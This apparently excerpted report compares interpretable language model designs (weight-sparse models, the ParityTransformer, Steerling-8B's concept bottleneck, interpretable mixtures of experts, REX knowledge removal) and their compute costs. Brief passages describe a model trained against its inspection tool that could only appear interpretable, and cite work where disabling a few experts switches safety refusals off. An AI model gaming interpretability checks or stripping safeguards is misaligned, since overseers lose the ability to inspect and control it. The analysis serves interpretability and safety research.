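New units sit between A and B, and each reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The team converted all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, then adjusted the remaining weights. The converted model's loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for the model they had trained to be sparse with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, not counting the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, while the sparse training used 2.9 billion. The converted model's circuits also passed the deletion check on all four tasks.

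Deleting weights from a trained model doesn't seem to make its circuits simpler. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that vision transformers, which classify images, had slightly larger circuits after researchers removed most of the weights.

If conversion also works at 99% sparsity or more, it could remove much of the training penalty. A developer would train an ordinary model and then use a little extra compute to make a sparse version. But conversion starts from a dense model, so research on dense models would have to continue.

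### The ParityTransformer

The ParityTransformer limits how many features are active instead of how many connections the model has. In each layer, the neurons receive only a description of the incoming information that uses a few features from a very long list. The model computes each feature's direction from the feature's number, whereas earlier codebooks stored the list.

Take feature 5, which is 101 in binary. Each coordinate of the direction looks at a fixed selection of the binary digits and counts the ones. An even count makes the coordinate positive and an odd count makes it negative, which is where the name comes from (parity means being even or odd). With four coordinates, this might give:

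| Digits the coordinate looks at | Ones among them | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | − |
| Second | 0 | + |
| Third | 1 | − |
| First and third | 2 | + |

The direction is then (−, +, −, +), scaled to a length of 1. The larger model has 2,048 coordinates, and the method can supply about four million features. Mack and colleagues chose the selections of digits so that any two features overlap by at most about 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. To save time, the model scores one group of features, keeps the strongest, and then scores only the features linked to those. Two-level versions narrow the search in this way once, and three-level versions do it twice.

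The directions are arbitrary until training gives them a use, so people still have to work out what each feature means. Attention is also unrestricted, because a version with the bottleneck before attention was harder to interpret.

### Recomputing the ParityTransformer's penalty

Mack and colleagues estimate that the ParityTransformer is 8 to 14 times as expensive to train as a dense model at 1.3 billion parameters. Multiplying their figures for extra tokens and extra time gives:

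| Version | Tokens needed, relative to dense | Time per token, relative to dense | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, two levels | 6.7 | 1.22 | 8 |
| 205 million parameters, two levels | 9.4 | 1.47 | 14 |
| 205 million parameters, three levels | 9.4 | 2.06 | 19 |

The lower end of their range matches the large model, but the upper end seems to come from the small one. A three-level version of the large model takes 1.55 times as long per token as a dense model. If it also needed 6.7 times as many tokens, its total penalty would be about tenfold.

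This comparison can't establish that the penalty falls from 14 to 8 as the model grows, though such a fall would be very good news. The large dense model was trained on 2.3 tokens per parameter and the small one on about 10, so the large one was further from efficient training. The large ParityTransformer was therefore compared with a weaker baseline, which could account for some or all of the improvement.

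The ParityTransformer also has to compete with a dense model that has sparse autoencoders attached. It does better in several ways:

- Its features almost never suffer from absorption, in which a feature for words beginning with S, say, stays silent on "snake" because a more specific feature covers that word.
- Simple classifiers that use a few of its features recognize concepts slightly more accurately (0.80, against 0.79 and 0.77 for two kinds of autoencoder).
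- People can push its output towards a chosen concept more effectively and with less damage to fluency.
- Changing its answers takes fewer edits. The advantage was smallest on a task that depends heavily on attention, which the bottleneck doesn't cover.

It scores lower on the automated description test, at 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89. So its features give people better control over the model but are harder to describe.

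### Trading width for sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models on children's stories to see whether adding neurons can make up for having few of them active at once. Their main Sparse Transformer, from October 2026, has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, and only eight neurons per layer can be active on any token. In the description test, its neurons were much easier to interpret than those of a dense model with the same loss.

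The model also has small circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that. One of them represents hunger, and setting it to a strongly negative value makes "eat" much less likely. The team tried 15 more prompts, and for 14 of them a circuit of at most 50 neurons also reached 95%. The median circuit size was 12 neurons.

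Across all 35 models, the loss roughly followed

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where K is the number of neurons that can be active and M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%. Making the layers about 2.3 times as wide brings it back down.

That sounds cheap, but it compares sparse models with one another. The dense model that matched the main Sparse Transformer had an M of 4, against 32, so the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons. In units of 256 × 256 weights, a standard attention step takes 4 and the neurons take 2M. Each sparse layer therefore has 68 units and each dense layer has 12. Both models trained on the same amount of text, so the penalty within the layers is about 5.7. Skipping the output weights of inactive neurons would reduce it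 to about 3. (Mixtures of experts use a similar trick to make models wider at little extra cost.)

Width can't make up for sparsity indefinitely. In the widest models with eight active neurons, 23% of the neurons were practically never active.

Another of the team's experiments suggests why dense networks are so efficient. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers of 8,192, which it did fairly accurately. A typical neuron in the small layer combined the roles of about 150 neurons in the large one. One neuron in the small layer, for example, responded to phrases about body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This sharing of neurons, called superposition, made the layer eight times smaller but much harder to read. The sparse layer's extra size looks more like a permanent requirement of readability than a gap that research will close, at least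 when the two designs do the same computation.

### What is missing at large scale

The largest of these models, the ParityTransformer, has 1.3 billion parameters. Training it took about 1.6 × 10^20 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Training GPT-3 took about 2,000 times as many.

None of these studies measures a sparse design's penalty against equally well-tuned dense models over a wide range of compute budgets, so nobody can tell whether the penalty at the size of a current frontier model would be a factor of 2, 8 or 80. It is also unclear whether weight-sparse models stay interpretable at larger sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still describes interpretability as hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

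The models in these studies are also trained only to predict the next token. After this stage, frontier developers train their models to follow instructions, reason through long problems and use tools, and sparse models might gain more or less from this than dense ones. No one yet knows what a circuit for such abilities would look like. The circuits people have read so far close strings, count brackets and choose pronouns. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if all goes well, so people might need other AI systems to make sense of them. They also think capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case making the weights sparse would not make the model understandable.

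## Do language models built around named concepts escape the trade-off?

OpenAI's sparse models have a high overhead because they make the whole network readable. Guide Labs leaves the transformer as it is and makes only the final step readable, which adds far less overhead. The company claims this overhead is small and fixed, but that is harder to establish.

### Concept bottlenecks and how they leak

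In 2020 Koh and colleagues described the concept bottleneck model, which makes a prediction in two steps. To name the bird in a photograph, for example, the model first scores the photograph on labelled concepts such as "yellow belly" and "hooked beak", then names the species using a weighted sum of those scores alone. If the model names the wrong species, a birdwatcher can see which concept it got wrong, correct the score and get a new answer.

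The second step cannot distinguish two species with the same scores, however different their photographs are. According to Gao and colleagues' survey of interpretable language models, strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard useful information that isn't on the list of concepts.

Training can get around this through concept leakage. The model might learn to score "yellow belly" at 0.91 for warblers and 0.97 for finches. Both scores mean yes, but the second step can use the difference to tell the birds apart. This improves accuracy, but the label no longer describes all the information in the score.

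Other researchers added an open side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that the second step can also use. This restores accuracy, but the more a model relies on the side channel, the less its named concepts explain. CB-LLM, a 2025 design by Sun and colleagues, applies this idea to language models. It uses adversarial training to remove concept information from the side channel so that the model can't express a labelled concept without using the label, but anything unlabelled still goes through the side channel.

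### How Steerling-8B works

Steerling-8B fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right. It starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills the one it is most confident about, and repeats. For each blank, the transformer produces a hidden state, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model would send this list straight to the output layer, but Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

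hidden state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known concepts are about 33,000 topics and styles with human-readable labels. The unknown concepts are about 100,000 other patterns the model learns on its own. Each concept has a fixed direction (its own list of 4,096 numbers) and an activation between 0 and 1 that depends on the text. The residual is whatever the concepts don't capture.

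A trillion tokens are too many to label by hand, so Guide Labs built Atlas, a system that collected tags from millions of documents, merged them into concepts, and trained a classifier to label 11 billion chunks of text. Madsen and colleagues showed people lists of words typical of 100 of the concepts. On a sample of these lists, people rated how well the labels fit, giving the Atlas labels 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50. In 17% of responses, though, people found the words incoherent or noisy.

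The labels apply to whole chunks, so the model must infer which tokens express a concept. If it gives each of three tokens a 50% chance of expressing the concept, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and training compares that figure with the chunk's label. Training also rewards the model for predicting text, for using unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss, and for keeping the two kinds from overlapping.

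To limit leakage, the developers replaced the model's concept activations with the true labels, which can't carry hidden information. They did this all of the time early in pretraining and half of the time after that, then phased it out in a later training stage because true labels aren't available when people use the model. Leakage could then return, and none of the paper's four measures of interpretability tests for it directly.

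### One word, traced through the sum

Suppose Steerling-8B has to fill the blank in "The county clerk counted every ___". Each concept adds its activation times a fixed push towards each possible word. With made-up numbers, the score for "ballot" might be:

| Part | Activation | Push towards "ballot" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "State elections" (known) | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| "Formal tone" (known) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
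| An unknown concept | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Other unknown concepts | – | – | 0.9 |
| Residual | – | – | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | | **8.0** |

Deleting the concept "state elections" while holding everything else fixed lowers the score for "ballot" by exactly 2.7, which reduces the odds of "ballot" against a word the concept doesn't affect by a factor of about 15. In the final version of the model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts can contribute to any one prediction, so a person could read the whole list.

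The sum is exact because Guide Labs defines the residual as the hidden state minus the concepts, so the three parts always add up to what the transformer would have sent to the output layer anyway. Anyone could split an ordinary model's hidden state in the same way, by choosing some labelled directions and calling the rest a residual. The important measure is how much of the prediction comes from the labelled part.

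The first version of the design had no residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a model that sends only the concepts to the output layer, so anything the concepts miss is lost. Madsen and colleagues later compared small models with and without a residual, and they kept it because the loss of capability without one was so large. The trade-off had reappeared, and Guide Labs used the residual to handle it. The finished model may not depend on the residual much, since Guide Labs reports in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that removing it has only a small effect on several benchmarks.

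### How much of a prediction has a label?

Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876, which is the combined size of the known and unknown contributions divided by the combined size of all three. In the example above, that is (2.9 + 4.1) / 8.0, or about 0.88. But the result would be the same if the known concepts contributed 0.5 and the unknown ones 6.5, and the paper has no separate figure for the known concepts. One experiment suggests that the unknown concepts matter a good deal, because storing them in a more compressed form lowered the concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80.

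The measure also ignores signs. If the known concepts add 5, the unknown ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 90%, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

People can sometimes name an unknown concept by looking at the words it promotes, and Guide Labs has published a sample of 50. This is post-hoc interpretation, but of parts the model actually uses.

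Labelled topics have a more basic limit. The concept "addition" has one fixed direction, so at a given activation its effects on "42" and "43" don't depend on which numbers are being added. Something else, such as an unknown concept or the residual, must make the model answer 42 to 17 + 25 and 43 to 17 + 26. Madsen and colleagues say that their labels mostly describe what a passage is about. A doctor who knows that an answer drew on "drug dosage" still doesn't know why the model chose 50 milligrams over 5.

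The opaque transformer underneath still determines how active each concept is. Guide Labs can estimate which words in the prompt activated a concept, but not the steps in between. The concept module's share of the parameters would also fall from 4% in Steerling-8B to less than 1% at the size of frontier models. This would reduce the module's relative overhead, but a larger share of the model would be opaque.

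### Is the penalty really fixed?

Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models on the same text: ordinary next-token models, diffusion models (which fill in blanks), and a version of each built around named concepts. They say the study covers three orders of magnitude of compute, but the training budgets they list run from 6 × 10^18 to 3.1 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more than the largest budget listed.

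For each family, they fitted the rate at which loss falls with compute, and separately the floor that no amount of compute can beat:

| Family | Loss falls as compute to the power | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 1.857 |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 |

They conclude that concepts impose a small fixed offset rather than a growing penalty. But the offset is in the exponents, so the gap in loss changes with scale. Here it shrinks, which looks even better than a fixed penalty. Madsen and colleagues are wary of this result because the size of the concept library makes the smallest models unusually bad and the improvement from there unusually steep. The study gives some evidence against a penalty that grows quickly, but it can't show the size at which the penalty levels off.

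The fitted floor for next-token models falls by 0.66 when concepts are added, which would mean that the best possible model could give the correct token nearly twice the probability. This is a warning sign, because adding concepts to a model doesn't make the text more predictable. The margins of error are wide enough that the true floors could be the same.

The two diffusion fits contradict each other. The fit for models with concepts predicts a loss of 2.61 with Steerling-8B's compute, but the fit for ordinary diffusion models implies that they could never get below 2.658. The fits can't both be right unless concepts make models better at predicting text, which nobody claims.

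Steerling-8B's loss was 2.72, within 0.11 of the prediction and much further from the 2.25 that a simpler extrapolation gave. This suggests that developers can use small interpretable models to plan large ones, although on the fitted curve an error of 0.11 corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in compute. But the prediction doesn't measure how much interpretability worsens performance, because Guide Labs didn't train an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model on the same data for comparison.

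### A rough estimate in compute

Madsen and colleagues don't report how much more compute the interpretable models need to reach the same loss. The calculation below is based on the plot axes in an earlier version of their paper, so it gives only ranges.

The best ordinary next-token model trained with 10^20 operations had a loss of about 2.45 to 2.65. The best interpretable model trained with 3.1 times as much compute had a loss of about 2.65 to 2.85, so at best it only matched the ordinary model. If its loss keeps falling on the same trend, the interpretable model would need somewhere between 3 and 27 times as much compute as the ordinary one to reach the same loss.

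The range is narrower for diffusion models. The ordinary diffusion model had a loss of about 3.25 to 3.45 at 10^20 operations, and the fitted line for the interpretable ones passes through about 3.34 at 3.1 times that compute. This implies a compute penalty of 2 to 4.5 times.

The concept module's own computation accounts for little of this. By the paper's formula, the module adds about 20% to the compute per token in a model with 400 million parameters and about 4% in one with 5 billion. The rest presumably comes from training the network on several objectives at once, and that part may not shrink as models grow.

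Even so, a penalty of 2 to 4.5 would be well below the ParityTransformer's 8 or more, and far below the 100 to 1,000 of OpenAI's sparse models. But Steerling-8B also offers much less interpretability, since those designs make parts of the network interpretable that it leaves opaque.

### What the benchmarks add

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that Madsen and colleagues say used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Its average was about 11% lower in relative terms, in line with the paper's claim of roughly 10%. The best of the six models scored 67.3%.

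Steerling-8B beat two of the models it was compared with, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, but only because of one test of school mathematics, on which it scored 44.4% and they scored 13.1% and 17.4%. Without that test, both score higher than Steerling-8B. The late stages of Steerling-8B's training included a lot of mathematics.

The gap widened after instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests. On a different set of six tests, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, which is 26% lower than the 45.4% average of five of the same competitors.

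Interpretability may not be to blame for all of this. The developers hid too much of the text during the second half of pretraining, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. They also included too little mathematics and code. Later training repaired much of the damage, but a team with more experience of diffusion models might have avoided it. The competitors differ from Steerling-8B in data, compute and architecture as well as interpretability, so the comparison shows that an interpretable model can be respectable without showing what interpretability cost. (The competitors are also old, dating from 2023 to early 2025.)

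### Do larger models become more interpretable?

Madsen and colleagues report that all four of their measures improve with compute. The measures are concept contribution, how well the model detects labelled concepts, how little known and unknown concepts overlap, and how well the words a concept promotes match its label. In *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), Guide Labs adds that larger models detect and separate concepts better, and that more training text makes concepts match their labels better.

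These trends are noisy. Compute alone explains 49% to 75% of the variation among the models. Treating size and training text separately raises that to between 62% and 94%, but a better fit to small models didn't always mean a better forecast. For Steerling-8B, the compute-only fit predicted an overlap of 2.16, and the fit that separates size and training text predicted 0.62. The actual overlap was 1.55, which is better than the first forecast but two and a half times the second. Instruction tuning then raised it to 2.86.

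The detection error of 0.002 is also less impressive than it sounds, because it is averaged over 33,000 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. If a typical chunk had ten labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of about 0.003. Guide Labs' AUC of 96.2% is a fairer measure, and means the model nearly always ranks a passage containing a concept above one without it.

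Another language model gave the match between concepts and labels a score of 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that many of the words are off-topic and 4 means that most of them fit.

### Could the model only look interpretable?

In a LessWrong post also titled *Steerling-8B*, the user simulus objects to training a model on concept labels at all, calling it an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tool that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model could learn to score well on the tool and appear interpretable even though the displayed concepts have no effect on its decisions.

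Madsen and colleagues have a good answer to the last part. The concepts lie on the path to the output, and deleting one changes the scores by exactly the amount shown, so they can't be mere decoration. Building them in also fixes their meaning in advance. As Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* points out, people can divide a finished model's activity along infinitely many directions, and nothing in the model makes one division the right one. Every model trained with the Atlas labels at least shares the same list of known concepts. (The unknown concepts don't have this advantage.)

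The objection is stronger if it is about what the labels mean. A concept labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender, which would mislead a person reading the label even though the arithmetic was exact. Madsen and colleagues give this example and count it as a failure of interpretability. Their definition therefore rules out such leakage, but that doesn't show that Steerling-8B is free of it.

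Steering partly tests whether a concept's label is accurate. If it is, strengthening the concept should produce text on that subject. After pretraining, this worked unevenly. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 2, giving steering 1.07 for expressing the concept and 0.97 for fluency, compared with 0.91 and 1.59 for naming the concept in the prompt. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered them, a problem they link to rarer concepts.

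The developers then trained the model to activate a concept when someone injects it and to produce words typical of its label. The scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. This training gives users real control, but the higher scores are weaker evidence that the labels were accurate, because the training was very close to the test. A more convincing test would be to try to recover unrelated information, such as gender, from the activation of "sports". Guide Labs has released the model's weights, so outsiders could run that test and also measure the share of each prediction that comes from labelled concepts. Checking the scaling study would be much harder, because the release did not include the training code.

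## Does splitting a network into modules make it easier to understand?

Guide Labs adds a readable step to the end of an opaque transformer. Another approach is to build a network from separate blocks, in the hope that it will be easier to understand because people can study one block at a time. Most leading language models already consist partly of such blocks, so researchers can test whether they are easier to understand.

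A network is structurally modular if its weights fall into separate blocks, and functionally modular if each block does one thing that a person could name. Structural modularity doesn't guarantee functional modularity. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) warns that even when designers give each block a role in advance, the blocks may still learn heavily overlapping representations.

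### How a mixture of experts works, and why it won

In a mixture of experts, each expert is a group of a layer's neurons. For each token, the router gives every expert a score, keeps the few highest and converts those into shares that add up to 1. The layer's output is then

output = share₁ × expert₁(token) + share₂ × expert₂(token) + …

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router keeps the top two. A softmax is usually used to convert their scores into weights, which gives the first expert 73% and the second 27%. The model saves computation by not running the other two on this token.

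Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses eight per layer on any token. It has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, so it needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size. (All 30 billion still have to fit in memory.)

Engineers at Google designed the modern mixture of experts in 2017 to make very large networks efficient. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that other researchers hoped it would also make networks easier to interpret. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that by April 2026, the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models, were all mixtures of experts. This is the clearest recent case of a new architecture winning out because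 of its efficiency.

### Why balanced experts get mixed jobs

A router tends to send nearly all inputs to a few experts, so the rest barely learn. To prevent this, developers add a penalty for uneven loads during training. Balanced loads also keep all the chips busy when the experts are on different chips.

This penalty makes it harder for experts to have readable roles, because topics differ in size. With eight experts and one active per token, each should receive 12.5% of the tokens. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 17% of the training data for Meta's Llama 3 was code. That is too much for one expert, so code has to be split up, while a topic as small as beekeeping has to share an expert with something else.

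The topics that share an expert may well be unrelated. Lasy and colleagues argue that two topics that rarely occur together can use the same weights with little confusion, whereas similar topics would interfere with each other. This is superposition again, with experts in place of neurons. They also argue that a small training batch contains only a few topics, so the penalty spreads each topic across all the experts. This second argument seems weaker for models trained on large batches, such as OLMoE, an open mixture of experts that used batches of 4 million tokens.

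### What experts specialize in

Lasy and colleagues tested whether each expert handles a single subject in OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 32. For each expert in one late layer, they found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would draw all 20 features from one group, while 20 features chosen at random would cover about 17 groups. The real experts averaged about 11 groups in both models. For example, one expert handled herbs and spices as well as instructions to C compilers.

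*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) is more hopeful. It describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each expert, and another used the label to predict which texts the expert was active on. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

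The test was fairly easy, though. Half the texts were true cases, so answering "active" every time would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues made only 15% of the texts true cases, which lowers that baseline to 0.26, and also required a closer match. On their test, Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. Longer descriptions, built from 45 features per expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60. An expert's behaviour can therefore be partly described, but the description is a list of tasks.

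Herbst and colleagues also tested how well single neurons inside the experts detect 58 concepts. The best neuron in a mixture of experts usually detected a concept better than the best one in a dense model, especially in mixtures that use a smaller fraction of their experts at once. But their method favoured the mixtures, because they searched every expert in every layer for the best neuron (1,024 experts in OLMoE) and tested each expert only on tokens the router had already sent there.

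Zhuo and colleagues, at the Chinese company ByteDance, measured how much each expert contributes to a feature instead of how often the router picks it. Because a layer's output is a weighted sum of its experts' outputs, they could divide each feature's activation exactly among the experts. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest contributor supplied 51% of a feature's activation on average, although the router's first choice got a share of only 23%. They then labelled the features that each expert mainly drives. Four experts had clear themes:

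| Theme | Share of this expert's features on the theme | Share among the other experts' features |
|---|---|---|
| Java programming | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web code | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Another expert in the same layer covered both algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness. Of the 128 experts, 21 dealt with the form of the text, such as punctuation and document structure, rather than with a subject.

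These results are more compatible than they first appear. The inputs that lead a router to choose an expert can be more varied than the expert's main contribution. Qwen's layers also have four times as many experts as gpt-oss-20b's, so there is less need for different functions to share an expert. In image models, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that one of 32 experts handled alligators, limousines and a quilt, and such mixing fell steadily as the number of experts rose to 1,024.

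Ye and colleagues suggest studying each token's path, the sequence of experts that process it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon takes different paths in a clock time, in Python code and before a list. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens that share a path through the middle layers often share a meaning, even across languages. Paths may help to explain a particular prediction, but nobody could inspect them all, because nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, counting only the top expert in each layer.

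### Building experts to be readable

The experts in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model are interpretable only by accident. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, which is designed to make them easier to interpret. Its neurons output exactly zero when their input is negative, and its router gives priority to the experts estimated to have the fewest active neurons.

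They first trained small models on records of chess games, because anyone can check a model's internal activity against the board. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each fact about the position, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the board:

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
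| The same, with neurons that can output zero | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X (also with the new router) | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The new router adds little to interpretability. The gain from replacing a dense model with an ordinary mixture of experts may not be due to modularity, because the mixture also had four times as many neurons in total. Yang and colleagues found that widening a dense model made it more interpretable too. They attribute the gains to having many neurons with few active at once, which a mixture of experts achieves with relatively little compute.

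MoE-X sacrifices about as little performance as any design for interpretable language models, though this has been shown only at sizes far below the frontier. Its English-language versions use 180 million and 555 million parameters per token. Compared with ordinary mixtures of the same size, the smaller version predicted text worse on three of four test sets, while the larger one did better on two and worse on two. In an automated test of whether a language model could describe single neurons, the smaller version roughly matched GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder attached, and the larger one scored higher. The design makes neurons easier to label but doesn't show how they work together.

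In *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), each layer has 262,144 (512 × 512) experts. Instead of storing them all separately, the layer stores two sets of 512 half-experts and forms each expert by pairing one from each set. One expert responds to letters in chemical formulas, such as the O in HClO, but it also responds to the F in "Formula F2".

The better version of Monet, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, against 52.0% for a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text. When the prompts included five worked examples, the scores were 55.0% and 56.7%. But Monet runs all of its half-experts on every token because that suits the hardware better, so it gives up the compute savings that made mixtures of experts popular. If ordinary mixtures are about twice as efficient as dense models, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, Monet is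 less efficient than ordinary mixtures by a factor of at least about 2.

It is also unclear how readable Monet is. In a chess test by Yang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival design, both versions of Monet scored below the plain dense model, with coverage scores of 0.312 and 0.283. Yang and colleagues suspect that building experts from pairs ties the experts' router scores together and stops them from working independently. In their survey of interpretable language models, Gao and colleagues add that having so many experts makes it more likely that some go almost unused.

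Work on such designs continues on a small scale. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) describes replacing layers of trained models with many small experts. In models with 124 million and 410 million parameters, the experts specialized moderately in things like months and punctuation. *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures*, a LessWrong post by someone building on Monet, is also a call for collaborators.

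### Deciding where knowledge goes

Developers can choose which text trains each block instead of waiting to see what the block learns. During training, each piece of text produces a gradient, a set of small adjustments to the weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies these adjustments by a mask that depends on the text, usually 1 for the weights that may change and 0 for the rest. The text still passes through the whole network but changes only the chosen weights. If developers let texts about viruses change only one block, they can later delete that block, which ideally removes most of what the model learned from those texts.

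Gradient routing and its direct successors have to start at the beginning of training, before the knowledge spreads. REX, a method from Shanghai AI Laboratory, works on a finished mixture of experts. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe the steps:

1. In each layer, find the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. Copy them to make new experts and weaken the originals.
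2. Continue training. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, while general text changes only the original ones, with the new ones switched off.
3. At the same time, train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
4. Delete the new experts, then use an older method to suppress hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the network.

Jin and colleagues applied this to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which originally answered 83.2% of the questions on a test of hazardous biology correctly. Guessing would get 25%. They then fine-tuned the edited models on 250 million tokens of ordinary text:

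| Method | Score after removal | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the older methods after fine-tuning | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The older methods mostly hide knowledge that stays in the weights, so ordinary training brings it back. Deleting the new experts changed the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than 3 points. The separation wasn't perfect, since the fourth step still needed some suppression. Someone could also restore the knowledge by training the model directly on hazardous text.

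*FlexOlmo* (2025) applies the same idea to data ownership. Organizations train experts separately on data they don't want to share, and a developer combines the experts into one model. If an organization withdraws, the developer can drop its expert without retraining the others.

### Readable and removable are different

Developers can delete experts without understanding how they work. Jin and colleagues know which text trained their experts and what the model can no longer do without them, but not how the experts store or use that knowledge. Deleting a block still helps an auditor, who can run the same tests with and without it, but wouldn't help anyone discover a dangerous ability that the developers hadn't thought to isolate.

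Deleting a readable expert may not remove its subject from the model either. In Qwen, 86.7% of the features driven by the Java expert concern Java, compared with only 1.9% for the other experts. But there are 127 other experts. If each drives about as many features as the Java expert does, together they drive nearly three times as many Java features (127 × 1.9% against 86.7%). Some of those may be labelling errors or features that several experts share. Still, deleting the Java expert would probably leave the model with a lot of Java knowledge.

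Developers have clearer reasons to invest in removability than in the other benefit. A company that publishes its weights cannot rely on outside filters, because users can switch them off. With REX, it could give approved researchers the full model and release a safer version of it to the public. Removing experts can also save money. Lasy and colleagues cite a study in which researchers deleted half of a model's experts and the model kept most of its ability on a chosen task, such as writing code. Data owners might also contribute text they would otherwise withhold if experts were trained separately.

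Knowing what each expert does is harder to sell, and it can make a model's safeguards easier to remove. Lasy and colleagues also cite work in which switching off a few experts reliably turned a model's safety refusals on or off. If safety behaviour depends on a few identifiable experts, anyone with the weights can disable it.

Readable experts are therefore most likely to spread where developers give up nothing to get them. Herbst and colleagues point out that developers are already moving towards models with more experts and fewer active at once, because these perform better for the same compute. Such models also had the cleanest neurons in the team's tests. Load balancing works against readable roles, but developers have little reason to give it up unless somebody pays them to.

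## How much of the gap comes from hardware and software built for dense networks?

Each expert in a mixture of experts is a small dense network, so it runs fast on the chips developers already own. A weight-sparse model runs poorly on the same chips because its few connections are scattered. This mismatch might account for part of the 100- to 1,000-fold compute penalty of OpenAI's sparse models, and better chips or software could remove that part.

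### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow at matrix multiplication, the operation that combines a layer's inputs with its weights. In the 2000s, researchers began using graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games. In 2012, a Google team needed 16,000 processor cores to classify pictures of cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

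Hooker also describes capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognizing images. Their unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs. Capsule networks might have disappointed people anyway, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Sparse networks are easier to assess, because researchers can estimate how much time a chip wastes on them.

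### Why a thousandth of the weights doesn't take a thousandth of the time

Moving a number from a GPU's main memory to its arithmetic circuits takes much longer than multiplying it. GPUs compensate by fetching a block of neighbouring weights at once and using each weight for many tokens. Circuits called tensor cores then multiply entire blocks in one instruction. According to Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its tensor cores and about 60 trillion on its other circuits.

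If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a chip that fetches weights in whole blocks moves almost entirely zeros. Fetching the nonzero weights one by one avoids that, but the chip then needs an address for each weight and usually can't use its tensor cores.
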